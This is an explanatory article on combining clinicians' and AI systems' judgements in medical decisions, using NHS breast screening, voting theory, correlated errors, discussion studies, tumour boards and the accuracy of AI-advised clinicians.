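# How many clinicians should join AI in a clinical decision, and how their judgements should be combined

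## The clinical decision, its participants and the measures of accuracy

A clinical decision is a choice about one patient, such as whether a scan shows disease or which treatment to offer. Usually one clinician makes it, but sometimes several do so together. Software trained on many past cases can now answer some of the same questions, most often by taking in an image and returning a score or a label. A hospital that buys such an AI system has to decide how to use its output and how many clinicians each case still needs. It could give the output to clinicians as advice, count it as one vote among several, or act on it without any clinician looking at the case.

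Breast screening is a good example of the options because some programmes already have written rules on how many people look at each case. Women without symptoms have breast X-rays (mammograms), and a reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for screening every three years from about age 50 until they turn 71.

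### One mammogram under five arrangements

Suppose a woman of 56 has a routine mammogram that shows a faint cluster of white specks. Such specks are often harmless but occasionally mark an early cancer. Radiologist A thinks they are harmless. Radiologist B would recall her. An AI system gives the image a high suspicion score. We will keep these three opinions fixed and change only which ones are used and how they are combined.

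If A is the only radiologist, A's opinion is the decision. The woman receives a normal result and hears nothing more for three years. American screening usually works this way. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* quotes an editorial in which Solveig Hofvind, who headed Norway's screening programme, and the radiologist Christoph Lee describe a "single-reader paradigm" in the United States.

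In double reading, two different radiologists, A and B, each interpret the scan. Many European countries use double reading, and *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024) makes it mandatory in England. If both radiologists would clear the woman, she goes back to routine screening. If both would recall her, some services recall her at once and others look at the case again to hold down a high recall rate. Here A and B disagree, so the case goes to arbitration, where one or more further clinicians settle the disagreement.

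Whether the woman in our example is recalled for tests depends on how the arbitrator interprets the specks. Services arbitrate in different ways. Of the 46 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, which covers screening between 2012 and 2014, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group that had to reach consensus. At a Dublin centre that AuntMinnie describes, three to five radiologists reviewed disputed cases at a biweekly meeting, and some of them might already have read the mammogram. English arbitrators need reading experience and must also take part in the assessment clinics where recalled women have further tests, so they learn which suspicions were unfounded. For this reason, Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) treats arbitration as a different competence from reading.

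When AI acts as an advisor, A opens the image with the AI's answer on the screen, perhaps a mark around the specks and a score beside it, and then makes the final decision. A might recall the woman because of the mark, or might dismiss it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that this leaves the clinician solely responsible for telling good advice from bad. Alternatively, A can record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, then choose whether to revise it. A service that keeps double reading can show the marks to both of its radiologists, which *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists as "concurrent overlay".

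A and the AI can also read the mammogram separately, neither seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second clinician decides. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule its name. In our case A clears the woman and the AI flags her, so B reads the mammogram and calls her back for tests. If A had agreed with the AI, B would not have read it. At least one human approves every decision, because either A agrees with the AI or B decides.

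When AI decides alone, a woman whose score passes a threshold gets a recall letter without any clinician having looked at her mammogram. *AI in breast screening mammography*, by de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, reports a questionnaire for British screening readers that included this option, alongside AI that sorts cases, AI that assists a reader and AI that replaces one of the two readers. A service can also let the AI decide some cases alone and pass the others to a clinician, which is called deferral.

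### Participants, visibility and the rule

The number of clinicians leaves out most of what matters about these arrangements. Advice and separate reading both start with A and the same AI system, but they differ in what A knows when forming an opinion and in who resolves a disagreement between A and the AI. A resolves it alone with advice, while B resolves it with separate reading.

Ordinary double reading also raises the question of whether readers should see each other's answers. The English programme's software has a "blind reading" setting that hides the first reader's opinion from the second, but services can choose whether to use it, and paperwork accompanying the case may reveal the opinion anyway. A second reader who knows that the first has cleared the mammogram is not giving a fully independent opinion. The same issue arises at the tiebreak. In the calculations in *Beyond AI advice*,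 the second clinician judges the case without any help from AI, whereas an English arbitrator can see the reason an earlier reader entered for a recall. The two procedures look almost identical on a flowchart, but they should not be assumed to perform equally well.

The last element is the aggregation rule, which turns the answers into a decision. If two radiologists read blind, the service could recall a woman when either of them flags her, recall her only when both do, or send disagreements to arbitration. The choice of rule changes which women come back for tests, even though the people and the information stay the same. Berger and colleagues explain that research on organisations has names for the first two rules. A structure in which one approval is enough is a polyarchy, and one that needs unanimous approval is a hierarchy.

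When an AI system returns a score, someone has to add a threshold to the rule, above which the score counts as "recall". Berger and colleagues consider this an advantage of machines, because a developer can tune a model to make one kind of error more often than another, and it is hard to train a person to do that consistently.

### Sensitivity, specificity, recall and interval cancers

Comparing arrangements means counting two kinds of error, which harm different people. A false alarm brings a healthy woman in for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, in which a clinician takes a small sample of tissue. A miss leaves a cancer to grow. The table below shows what happens to 1,000 women in the English programme. The counts are approximate because they combine three published figures from different years: 9 cancers found per 1,000 women screened, from NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram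 hits 10-year high* (2026); 4 recalls per 100 women, from *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025); and about 3 cancers found after a normal result, from *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for tests | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Not recalled | 3 | 957 | 960 |
| Total | 12 | 988 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test or reader flags, here 9 of 12, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test or reader clears, here 957 of 988, or about 97%. The recall rate is the share of all screened women who come back for tests, here 4%. Most recalled women do not have cancer. In 2023–24, according to NHS England (2025), the programme referred 68,664 women for further checks and found cancer in 16,677, about one in four.

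An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. The three women at the bottom left of the table have interval cancers, so filling in that cell takes up to three years of follow-up after the screening.

The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* (2024) set limits on these measures. An acceptable service recalls fewer than 9% of women at a first screen and fewer than 4% at later ones. Its rate of invasive interval cancers per 1,000 women is below 0.65 in the first year after a screen, 1.40 in the second and 1.65 in the third, or 3.7 over all three years.

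Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is not very informative here. A machine that cleared every woman would be right 988 times in 1,000 and would find no cancers. Sensitivity also has a weakness, because it depends on what counts as a miss. *Interval cancers explained* reports that, of every 100 interval cancers reviewed, 80 had a normal earlier mammogram, 13 had signs that most readers would not have detected, and 7 had signs that most readers would have detected. If those with a normal earlier mammogram no longer count as misses, the three interval cancers in the table fall to 0.6 and sensitivity rises from 75% to about 94%, though the reading has not changed. Sensitivities from two studies are comparable only if both studies followed the women for a similar time and defined a miss in the same way.

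These measures can also be used to compare rules for combining readers' judgements. As an invented example, suppose that each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and that their errors are independent. If either of two readers can recall a woman, a cancer is missed only when both miss it, so sensitivity rises to 96%. But a healthy woman now avoids recall only if both read her correctly, so specificity falls to about 90%. If both must agree on a recall, sensitivity drops to 64% and specificity rises to 99.8%. If a third reader of the same skill settles disagreements, sensitivity is about 90% and specificity about 99%, both higher than a single reader's. The European Commission describes the same trade-off in a document on double reading, noting that recalling every woman whom either reader flags necessarily lowers specificity, but that arbitration or consensus can limit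 or avoid the loss.

Real readers will gain less than this because their errors are correlated. They misread the same cases more often than they would by chance, since a faint cancer is hard for any reader to see.

The example also explains the remark in the English guidance that an arbitrator cannot increase sensitivity. The arbitrator sees cases that at least one reader has flagged (and, in some services, women who reported a symptom), so a cancer that A and B both cleared does not normally reach arbitration. Arbitration can remove false alarms, but it can also remove a real cancer.

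### Accuracy on a set of cases and benefit to patients

Much research on AI in medicine uses a fixed set of old cases with known diagnoses. Such studies are quick and cheap, and researchers can test several systems on the same images. *UK National Screening Committee's approach to reviewing evidence on artificial intelligence* describes how these studies differ from screening.

One difference is that radiologists perform quite differently in a test session than in a clinic, which that paper calls the laboratory effect. Test sets are also often enriched to contain far more cancers than the dozen or so per 1,000 in the table, and no woman's treatment depends on the answer in a test session.

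Another problem is differential verification, in which different patients get different tests to establish the true diagnosis. In an archive of old mammograms, the women whom the original readers recalled had further tests, sometimes including a biopsy, but the women they cleared did not. If an AI system flags one of the cleared women, it may have found a cancer that both readers missed or raised a false alarm, and researchers can tell which only if a cancer surfaced later. The original readers' decisions therefore affect the diagnoses against which researchers judge the AI.

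A prospective study avoids part of this problem by putting the AI into the working service and following the women from then on. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, written for general readers, likewise distinguishes finding known cancers in old images from knowing whether patients did better, which requires years of follow-up. The systematic review *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* calls for evidence, especially on interval cancers, before AI reads alone.

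An arrangement that finds more cancers is better for patients only if enough of the extra cancers are dangerous and treating them early makes a difference. According to *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, the main risk of screening is that it finds a cancer that would never have caused harm. A woman with such a cancer counts as a success in the top left cell of the table, even though she may have surgery she did not need.

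### Diagnosis and treatment choice

Whether a breast contains a cancer does not depend on anyone's preferences, and a biopsy or later follow-up can reveal the answer. Researchers can therefore mark each judgement right or wrong and compare the accuracy of different ways of combining judgements.

Treatment is different, as ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) shows. In DCIS the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some cases would become invasive cancer and others would never cause problems. According to the English screening standards, some experts see the detection of DCIS as overdiagnosis that leads to anxiety and unnecessary surgery, while others think it important because DCIS can be a precursor of invasive disease. The screening programme aims to maximise detection of non-invasive cancer until there is definitive evidence, and trials are testing active monitoring as an alternative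 to surgery for DCIS that seems low-risk.

Part of this dispute is factual. Clinicians or an AI system can estimate well or badly how often low-risk DCIS progresses, and it makes sense to combine their estimates. But even if everyone agreed on the risk, one woman might want surgery because she could not live with the uncertainty, and another with the same risk might prefer monitoring. Neither would be making an error. A unanimous vote for surgery by three clinicians and an AI system would not change that, because the vote leaves out how much each outcome matters to the woman. Under the NHS guide, the specialist team accordingly explains the options to help her decide.

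The distinction is not absolute, because the decision to recall also involves a value judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found. But a screening programme makes that judgement once, for everybody, through its limits on recall. The readers and the AI then work to the same target, and one can measure how close they get.

### Why the number of clinicians matters

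The most obvious reason is the demand on clinicians' time. English services screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25, so double reading took about 4.3 million readings before any arbitration. The programme expects each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, and at that minimum the work would take 860 readers. O'Hare, in a news article for Imperial College London, puts the British shortfall of clinical radiologists at 29%, or almost 2,000 posts, and reports a forecast of 39% by 2029. Second readings also leave clinicians less time for biopsies and clinics.

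The number of clinicians also changes which errors occur, as the arithmetic above shows, and the effect depends on the rule for combining their judgements. Adding a second reader produces more false alarms if either reader's flag is enough for a recall, and more misses if both readers must flag the case.

The number of clinicians also affects who can explain the decision afterwards. Under the screening programme's guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2021), when a woman develops one, at least two reviewers judge her earlier mammogram before they see the images from her diagnosis. If they all agree that the cancer was obvious on that mammogram, the service has a statutory duty of candour to give her an explanation. After double reading, the service has at least two recorded opinions and two people who can say what they saw. If AI read the mammogram alone, the service has a score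 and could question only the people who chose the system and set its threshold.

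## Groups of clinicians: how many, and by vote or by discussion

### The majority-vote theorem

The simplest way to combine several clinicians is to have each judge the case alone and then take the answer that most of them gave. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this improves on a single judge. Suppose that n judges choose between two answers, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. If n is odd, so that no vote can tie, the majority is right with probability

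P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of judges who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k judges out of n. When p is above one half, P(n) rises with every added pair of judges and approaches 1. When p is below one half, it falls towards 0, so enlarging a group of clinicians who are usually wrong makes the group wrong more often.

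If three clinicians are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4% of cases (the 3 is there because any of them could be the one who is wrong). The majority is therefore right in 89.6% of cases. With five such clinicians, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases, and with seven, in 96.7%.

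The first two extra clinicians add 9.6 percentage points, the next two add 4.6 and the two after that add 2.5. The gains shrink because two new votes can overturn a result only if the margin was one vote, and such margins become rarer as the group grows. Among three clinicians, the majority is wrong by one vote in 9.6% of cases, and two more clinicians correct the result if both are right, which has a probability of 64%. The majority is right by one vote in 38.4% of cases, and two more clinicians overturn the correct result if both are wrong, which has a probability of 4%. The two extra votes therefore correct the result in 6.1% of all cases and make it wrong in 1.5%, a net gain of 4.6 points.

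A service doesn't have to collect every vote. If the first two of three clinicians agree, the third cannot change the outcome. Two independent clinicians who are each 80% accurate agree in 68% of cases. Asking the third only when they disagree therefore takes an average of 2.32 judgements per case and gives the same decisions as always asking all three.

### Errors that clinicians share

The assumption that clinicians' errors are independent is the one most likely to fail. Clinicians learn from the same textbooks and look at the same image, and a misleading sign can fool all of them. If they all see the same AI advice before voting, they may share its mistakes too.

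Suppose that in 40% of cases all members of the group share one judgement, which is right 80% of the time, and that in the other 60% they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × P(n), where P(n) is the probability that a majority of n independent clinicians is right. Three clinicians reach 85.8%, compared with 89.6% if they always judged independently. No group can exceed 92%, however large, because in 8% of cases (20% of 40%) everyone holds the same wrong opinion.

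It is probably more realistic to assume that cases differ in difficulty. In the last column, 80% of cases are straightforward, and each clinician gets 90% of those right. The other 20% are deceptive, and each clinician gets only 40% right. Errors are independent within each type of case. Average accuracy is still 80%, but adding members has a quite different effect.

| Group size | Independent errors | One shared judgement in 40% of cases | One case in five deceptive |
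|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 90.8% | 85.3% |
| Limit | 100% | 92.0% | 80.0% |

In the last column, five is the best group size. Larger groups gain almost nothing on the straightforward cases and keep getting worse on the deceptive ones, where adding clinicians makes a wrong majority more likely. A very large group would do no better than one clinician.

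The clinicians in all three columns are right 80% of the time, so a hospital that knows only its clinicians' average accuracy can't tell which column applies to it. To find out, it would have to test several clinicians on the same cases, with known diagnoses, and count how often they get the same case wrong. The result matters for the budget, because having a third reader for every mammogram would take 50% more readings than double reading.

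### Weights for judges of unequal accuracy

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, which wastes information if some are known to be better. For independent judges, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's probability of being right. The group adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total.

Independent judgements combine by multiplying their odds, which is equivalent to adding the logarithms of those odds. A clinician who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Two such clinicians who agree have odds of 16 to 1, and three have odds of 64 to 1. An AI system that is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. In natural logarithms, the weights are 2.94 for the AI, 2.77 for two agreeing clinicians and 4.16 for three. The AI should therefore outweigh two clinicians who both disagree with it, but not three.

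The AI's advantage over two clinicians is narrow. When both disagree with it, the odds are 19 to 16 in its favour, a 54% chance that it is right. If its accuracy falls below about 94.1%, the clinicians are more likely to be right. So if the AI was 95% accurate on the developer's clean test images but is 93% accurate in a particular hospital, the two clinicians' answer should prevail. The calculation also assumes that both answers were equally likely before anyone looked and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Neither is true in screening, but one can add a term for how common the disease is and move the threshold to reflect the harm of each error.

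Correlated errors change the result more. If the clinicians share one judgement in 40% of cases, as in the earlier example, two of them are both right in 70.4% of all cases and both wrong in 10.4%. When they agree, the odds that they are right are therefore 6.8 to 1, which gives their agreement a weight of 1.91. Three clinicians are all right in 62.7% of cases and all wrong in 8.5%, which gives a weight of 2.00. The third clinician adds almost nothing, and the AI, with a weight of 2.94, now outweighs all three together. Even a hundred unanimous clinicians would not outweigh it, because unanimity in so large a group is a sign that this is one of the cases where they all share a judgement.

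That version favours the AI because it treats the AI's errors as independent of the clinicians'. An AI that learned from clinicians' labels, or that has difficulty detecting the same faint cancers, will tend to make errors on the same cases as they do. Its agreement with a clinician is then weaker evidence that both are right, and adding its weight to theirs overstates the group's certainty. Setting weights properly therefore requires data on how often the judges err on the same cases, as well as a score for each judge.

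### Quorum rules in mammography

Unlike the majority rule and the weights above, a quorum rule can treat "disease" and "no disease" asymmetrically. It recalls a patient when the share of readers who flag her reaches a set threshold, which can be well below one half.

A lower threshold helps when most readers miss a sign but few report it when it is absent. Suppose each of five independent readers spots a certain kind of cancer 40% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy women. Under a majority vote, the group would find only 32% of these cancers. If two flags are enough for a recall, the group finds 66% and raises false alarms on 2.3% of healthy women, both better than a single reader. The threshold has to lie between the average reader's false positive rate (the share of healthy patients flagged) and the average sensitivity.

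Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested these rules on real readings from an earlier study, in which 101 American radiologists made 16,813 interpretations of 182 test mammograms, or about 92 per mammogram. They simulated groups by drawing up to 15 radiologists at random and applying each rule to their recorded answers, and repeated this 2,500 times for each rule and group size. For the quorum rules, they used half of the mammograms to set the threshold, halfway between the average sensitivity and the average false positive rate, and tested the rule on the other half. A weighted version multiplied each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), with p estimated from the first half.

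Under all three rules (majority, quorum and weighted quorum), groups of radiologists found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the average single radiologist. They also did better on average than the best radiologist in the group. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate overall than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority rule. Adding radiologists beyond about nine made little difference.

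Single radiologists in this test had a sensitivity of 76.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%. When Wolf and colleagues tuned the threshold, groups of five could either raise sensitivity to 86.1% with about the same false positive rate, or cut the false positive rate to 22.6% with about the same sensitivity. Five independent readers with the same average rates as the single radiologists, voting by simple majority, would have improved on both measures at once, with a sensitivity of 90.9% and a false positive rate of 21.4%. The difference gives an idea of how correlated the real readers' errors were.

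Gains of this size may well not carry over to screening. These radiologists' false positive rate of 33.6% is more than ten times the rate in the English figures given earlier, so they were behaving very differently from readers in a working service. Readers in a working service raise few false alarms, which leaves fewer for a vote to remove. Wolf and colleagues also accept that specialists' viewing time is costly, and suggest that two radiologists read each mammogram first, with a larger group voting only when those two disagree.

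### Groups of unequal skill

Averages over random groups can hide groups that should rely on their best member instead of voting. Suppose the best of three independent clinicians is right 90% of the time and the other two 80%. Their majority is right in 92.8% of cases, so voting improves on the best clinician alone. If the other two are right only 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 86.8%, because the two weaker clinicians overrule the best one's correct judgements more often than they correct the wrong ones.

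Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, looked for this effect in existing data on breast and skin cancer. The data included more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, according to *Diagnoses*, a Max Planck Society article about the work. The researchers combined the doctors' judgments by following either the majority or the most confident doctor. The group did better than its best member only when the doctors had similar accuracy. When their accuracies differed too much, the combined decision was worse than the best doctor's, regardless of the group's size or the best doctor's accuracy.

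Spine imaging shows the same pattern. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, which also covers MRI scans, found that pooling raised both sensitivity and specificity, but beat the best rater only when the raters were of similar ability. Because pooling beats the average reader, a hospital should pool when it doesn't know who its best reader is. If it knows that one reader is much better than the others, it should rely on that reader or weight the votes.

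It is difficult to find out which clinicians are more reliable. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group decisions, recommends weighting votes by reliability but raises the question of how to assess it. *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard et al., 2024) combined general practitioners' independent diagnoses in virtual groups of three to nine, counting one diagnosis per doctor (ranked lists of diagnoses need a different rule). Equal votes were substantially more accurate than the average doctor, and the gain grew with group size. Choosing by seniority, an obvious substitute for reliability, reduced accuracy.

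In later work, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues proposed measuring how often a person's decisions match other people's. If most judges are right more often than not, accurate judges will tend to agree with one another, so similarity to others can be used to estimate accuracy when there is no record of results. Similarity strongly predicted accuracy in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and general knowledge. The method is likely to be least trustworthy on deceptive cases, which mislead most clinicians, because a clinician who correctly disagreed with colleagues would look unreliable.

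### Following the most confident clinician

When two clinicians disagree, there is no majority, but they could follow whichever of them is more confident. This works if people are more confident when they are right, as medical students are to a degree. *Whether two heads are better than one is the wrong question* (Hautz, Hautz and Kämmer, 2020) cites a test in which 283 students worked through the same cases. Their average confidence was 57.3% in correct diagnoses and 41.8% in wrong ones. *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues, 2017) found, in simulations with 285 students, that following the most confident member was the best rule for groups of four or fewer. For Blanchard's general practitioners, though, confidence helped little.

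A more basic problem with the rule is that confidence partly tracks how popular an answer is. In Koriat (2015), people are more confident in the right answer on questions that most people answer correctly, and in the wrong answer on questions that most people get wrong. Following the more confident member of a pair beats the better member on the first kind of question but does worse than the worse member on the second.

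*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* extends this to single experts who judged the same case twice, months apart. When an expert had given two conflicting diagnoses, taking the more confident one improved accuracy on "kind" cases, which most experts get right, and lowered it on "wicked" ones, which most get wrong. So choosing by confidence cannot correct the errors that a majority vote makes on wicked cases. Confidence may still be useful for deciding when to ask someone else, because experts were less confident about cases on which other experts disagreed, and the less confident they were, the more likely they were to change their diagnosis the second time.

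### Voting compared with discussion

A vote uses only the clinicians' answers. In a discussion, a clinician can also give a colleague a good reason to change position, for example by pointing to a mark on the image or mentioning something the patient said. But members may also go along with the majority just because it is the majority, or put harmony above the quality of the decision (groupthink). Wolf and colleagues prefer fixed rules, partly to avoid groupthink and partly so that nobody has to find a time to meet. Hautz and colleagues object that fixed rules leave out what a conversation can produce, such as an answer no member would have reached alone.

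Few studies directly compare voting with discussion. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* (Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 studies of group decisions about patients, leaving out radiology and pathology. Participants worked as a group in eight of the studies and individually in six, and only one study compared the two approaches.

In that experiment, which Hautz and colleagues describe in their 2020 article, 88 medical students diagnosed virtual emergency patients alone or in pairs. The pairs were right 67.8% of the time and the individuals 50%. To test whether talking mattered or just having two people, the researchers randomly matched students who had worked alone and took the more confident diagnosis from each match. These artificial pairs were right 56.7% of the time. In Kämmer and colleagues' simulations, it took the most confident diagnosis from three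 independent students to outperform two who talked, so talking helped about as much as adding one student. The participants were students, not experienced doctors, and Hautz and colleagues warn that such a comparison can't show which part of working together made the difference.

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared votes with discussion on 1,100 chest X-rays. Six of the nine participating radiologists read each image alone. They then formed two panels of three, and each panel discussed its disagreements anonymously, in writing, on a website. A majority vote settled any disagreements that remained. The two panels did not communicate with each other, so the researchers could measure how closely they agreed about the same images. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect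 agreement.

| Finding | Two single readers | Majority vote in each panel | Any one reader's flag is enough | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

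Voting improved agreement for every finding, and discussion then raised it considerably further for two of them, fractures and fluid in the lungs. A subtle fracture is easy to overlook but hard to deny once someone points it out. A majority vote discards it if only one radiologist saw it, but after discussion the others usually accepted it. Counting a fracture as present whenever any radiologist flagged it gave the same improvement without a discussion. With fluid in the lungs, radiologists see the same faint signs but disagree about how much is abnormal, and agreement stayed low even after discussion. Discussion slightly reduced agreement on nodules, mainly because one panel tended to hedge instead of calling them absent.

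This study measured agreement between panels, not correctness. The researchers had no CT scans to confirm the findings, and two panels can agree on a wrong answer, especially if their members trained in the same way. Disagreement is more informative, because when two panels contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. The distinction also affects the weights discussed above, because developers often use a panel's majority vote as the answer key for an AI system. A reported accuracy of 95% may therefore mean that the AI matched a panel 95% of the time.

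Clinicians can also exchange estimates without talking. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,941 clinicians through a phone app for a randomised experiment. Each read a short case, estimated the patient's risk of a bad outcome and recommended a treatment, then had two chances to revise. Before each revision, participants in one condition saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous peers, while those in the other reconsidered without it. Accuracy, measured as closeness to the accepted risk on a scale from 0 to 100%, rose from 76.3% to 81.3% with the peers' estimates and from 76.8% to 79.3% without them, so reconsidering the case accounted for about half of the gain.

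Most of the benefit went to the clinicians who had started furthest from the truth. The least accurate quarter improved by 14.5 points more than the same quarter in the comparison group, while the most accurate quarter got no worse. Centola and colleagues' explanation is that clinicians with accurate estimates change them less, so over several rounds they pull the others towards the truth. Treatment recommendations also improved, although clinicians did not see which treatments their peers had chosen.

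The case for discussion is strongest when the members know different things. Suppose one doctor knows that a patient has been abroad, another has seen the rash and a third has the blood results. Each fact alone suggests a common infection, but together they suggest a rare one, so a vote without discussion would be unanimous for the wrong diagnosis. Radcliffe and colleagues list three experiments in which researchers gave members of a medical team different information about a simulated patient. In one, the teams also received instructions about sharing what they knew, since discussion helps only if the person with the crucial fact mentions it.

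Urgency also affects whether discussion helps. Hautz and colleagues cite research in which trauma teams took longer to reach the correct diagnosis when members talked to the whole room. In ambiguous cases that were not life-threatening, however, talking to the room was associated with better performance.

### Tumour boards

A tumour board is a meeting at which specialists agree on a treatment plan for a cancer patient. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards*, a prospective study of 100 patients, describes how one works at a hospital in Van, Turkey. There, the patient's own doctor circulates the case a week ahead. At the meeting, radiologists go through the images on a projector, and the specialists discuss the case until they reach a consensus. Surgeons, oncologists and pathologists are not interchangeable judges of one question, so the majority-vote theorem fits a tumour board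 poorly.

Researchers have begun to ask large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for recommendations on the same cases. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, attributes this interest to rising cancer incidence and the growing amount of genetic data that boards must interpret. Earlier software only gathered scattered records for prostate cancer cases and shortened the time doctors spent preparing.

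Studies often test whether a model recommends what the board recommended. In *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models*, ChatGPT-4o matched the board in 84% of 25 simulated head and neck cases, and Llama 3 in 92%. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, one model agreed substantially with the board's past decisions and a more cautious one agreed less. The weakness of this test, as with the chest X-ray results, is that a model scores higher by repeating the board's mistakes than by correcting them.

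*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* comes closer to showing what AI adds to a meeting. The board discussed 17 real patients and made its decisions as usual. It then saw recommendations from two small language models running on local computers and could revise its decisions. One model matched the board on whether to aim for a cure or for relief of symptoms in 16 of the 17 cases, and the other did so in 10. The models named the same first treatment as the board in only 6 and 7 cases. The board changed one of its 17 recommendations (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%).

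This order keeps the board's first decision independent of the AI and makes any change visible, but it can't show how a board would reason if it had the AI's recommendation from the start. Deroy and Bahrami (2026), in *Collective intelligence in clinical medicine*, argue that the future lies in teams of people and AI systems deliberating together. A convincing test would randomly assign cases to boards with and without the AI's output and then follow the patients, because agreement with the usual board can't show whether the AI improved its decisions. In the one case where the head and neck board changed its plan, the model had drawn attention to a follow-up examination that nobody had yet carried out, which a vote between treatments could not have done.

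## Showing the AI's answer to the clinician before the decision

The head and neck tumour board saw the AI's recommendations only after making its own decisions. More often, a clinician sees the AI's answer before deciding, which Berger and colleagues call the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside experts. This approach is appealing because it needs only one clinician per case and a person still makes the final decision. How well it works depends on what clinicians do when the AI's answer differs from their own.

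### The accuracy of an advised clinician

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous. The clinician forms an opinion and then looks at the AI's answer. If the two match, the clinician has no reason to change anything. If they differ, exactly one of them is right, and the clinician has to work out which. Berger and colleagues turn this sequence into a formula:

accuracy = pH · pAI + pH · (1 − pAI) · (1 − F) + (1 − pH) · pAI · H

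Here pH is the clinician's accuracy without advice and pAI is the AI's accuracy. When the clinician first disagrees with the AI, H is the share of correct advice they accept and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The formula adds the cases where the clinician and the AI are both right, where the clinician is right and rejects wrong advice, and where the clinician is wrong and accepts correct advice.

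Suppose the clinician is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, with independent errors. For H and F we can use the averages that Berger and colleagues found in ten datasets, four of them medical: people accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 680 and both are wrong in 30, and the advice changes nothing in these cases. In 120 cases only the clinician is right, and the clinician keeps the right answer in 96 and gives it up in 24. In the remaining 170 only the AI is right, and the clinician accepts the correction in 58 and rejects it in 112. The total is 680 + 96 + 58 = 834 right answers, or 83.4%.

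So the advice improves the clinician's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, but the result is still below the 85% the AI would have reached alone. The main reason is the 112 cases in which the clinician rejected a correct answer from the AI. A clinician who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would reach 97%, missing only the 30 cases in which both were wrong. If the errors are correlated, there is less room for improvement. With both wrong in 70 cases instead of 30, and the same individual accuracies, the advised clinician reaches 82.8% and the highest achievable accuracy falls to 93%.

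The acceptance rates are rough. The ten datasets include lay people judging hotel reviews as well as dermatologists judging skin lesions. In the medical datasets, the same clinicians answered with and without the AI's advice, which showed who changed their answers. But in two of them, endoscopists gave their two answers at least two weeks apart, so some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. The example shows how clinicians who see the AI's answer before deciding can do worse than the AI alone, but a hospital would need its own figures to know whether its clinicians do.

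### Discrimination and response bias

A clinician might accept only 34% of right advice because good advice is hard to tell from bad, or because of a general reluctance to change an answer. The remedies would be different, so it helps to measure the two separately. Berger and colleagues do this with signal detection theory, a method that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It uses two quantities:

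d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias, c, is the tendency to reject advice (positive c) or accept it (negative c) regardless of its quality.

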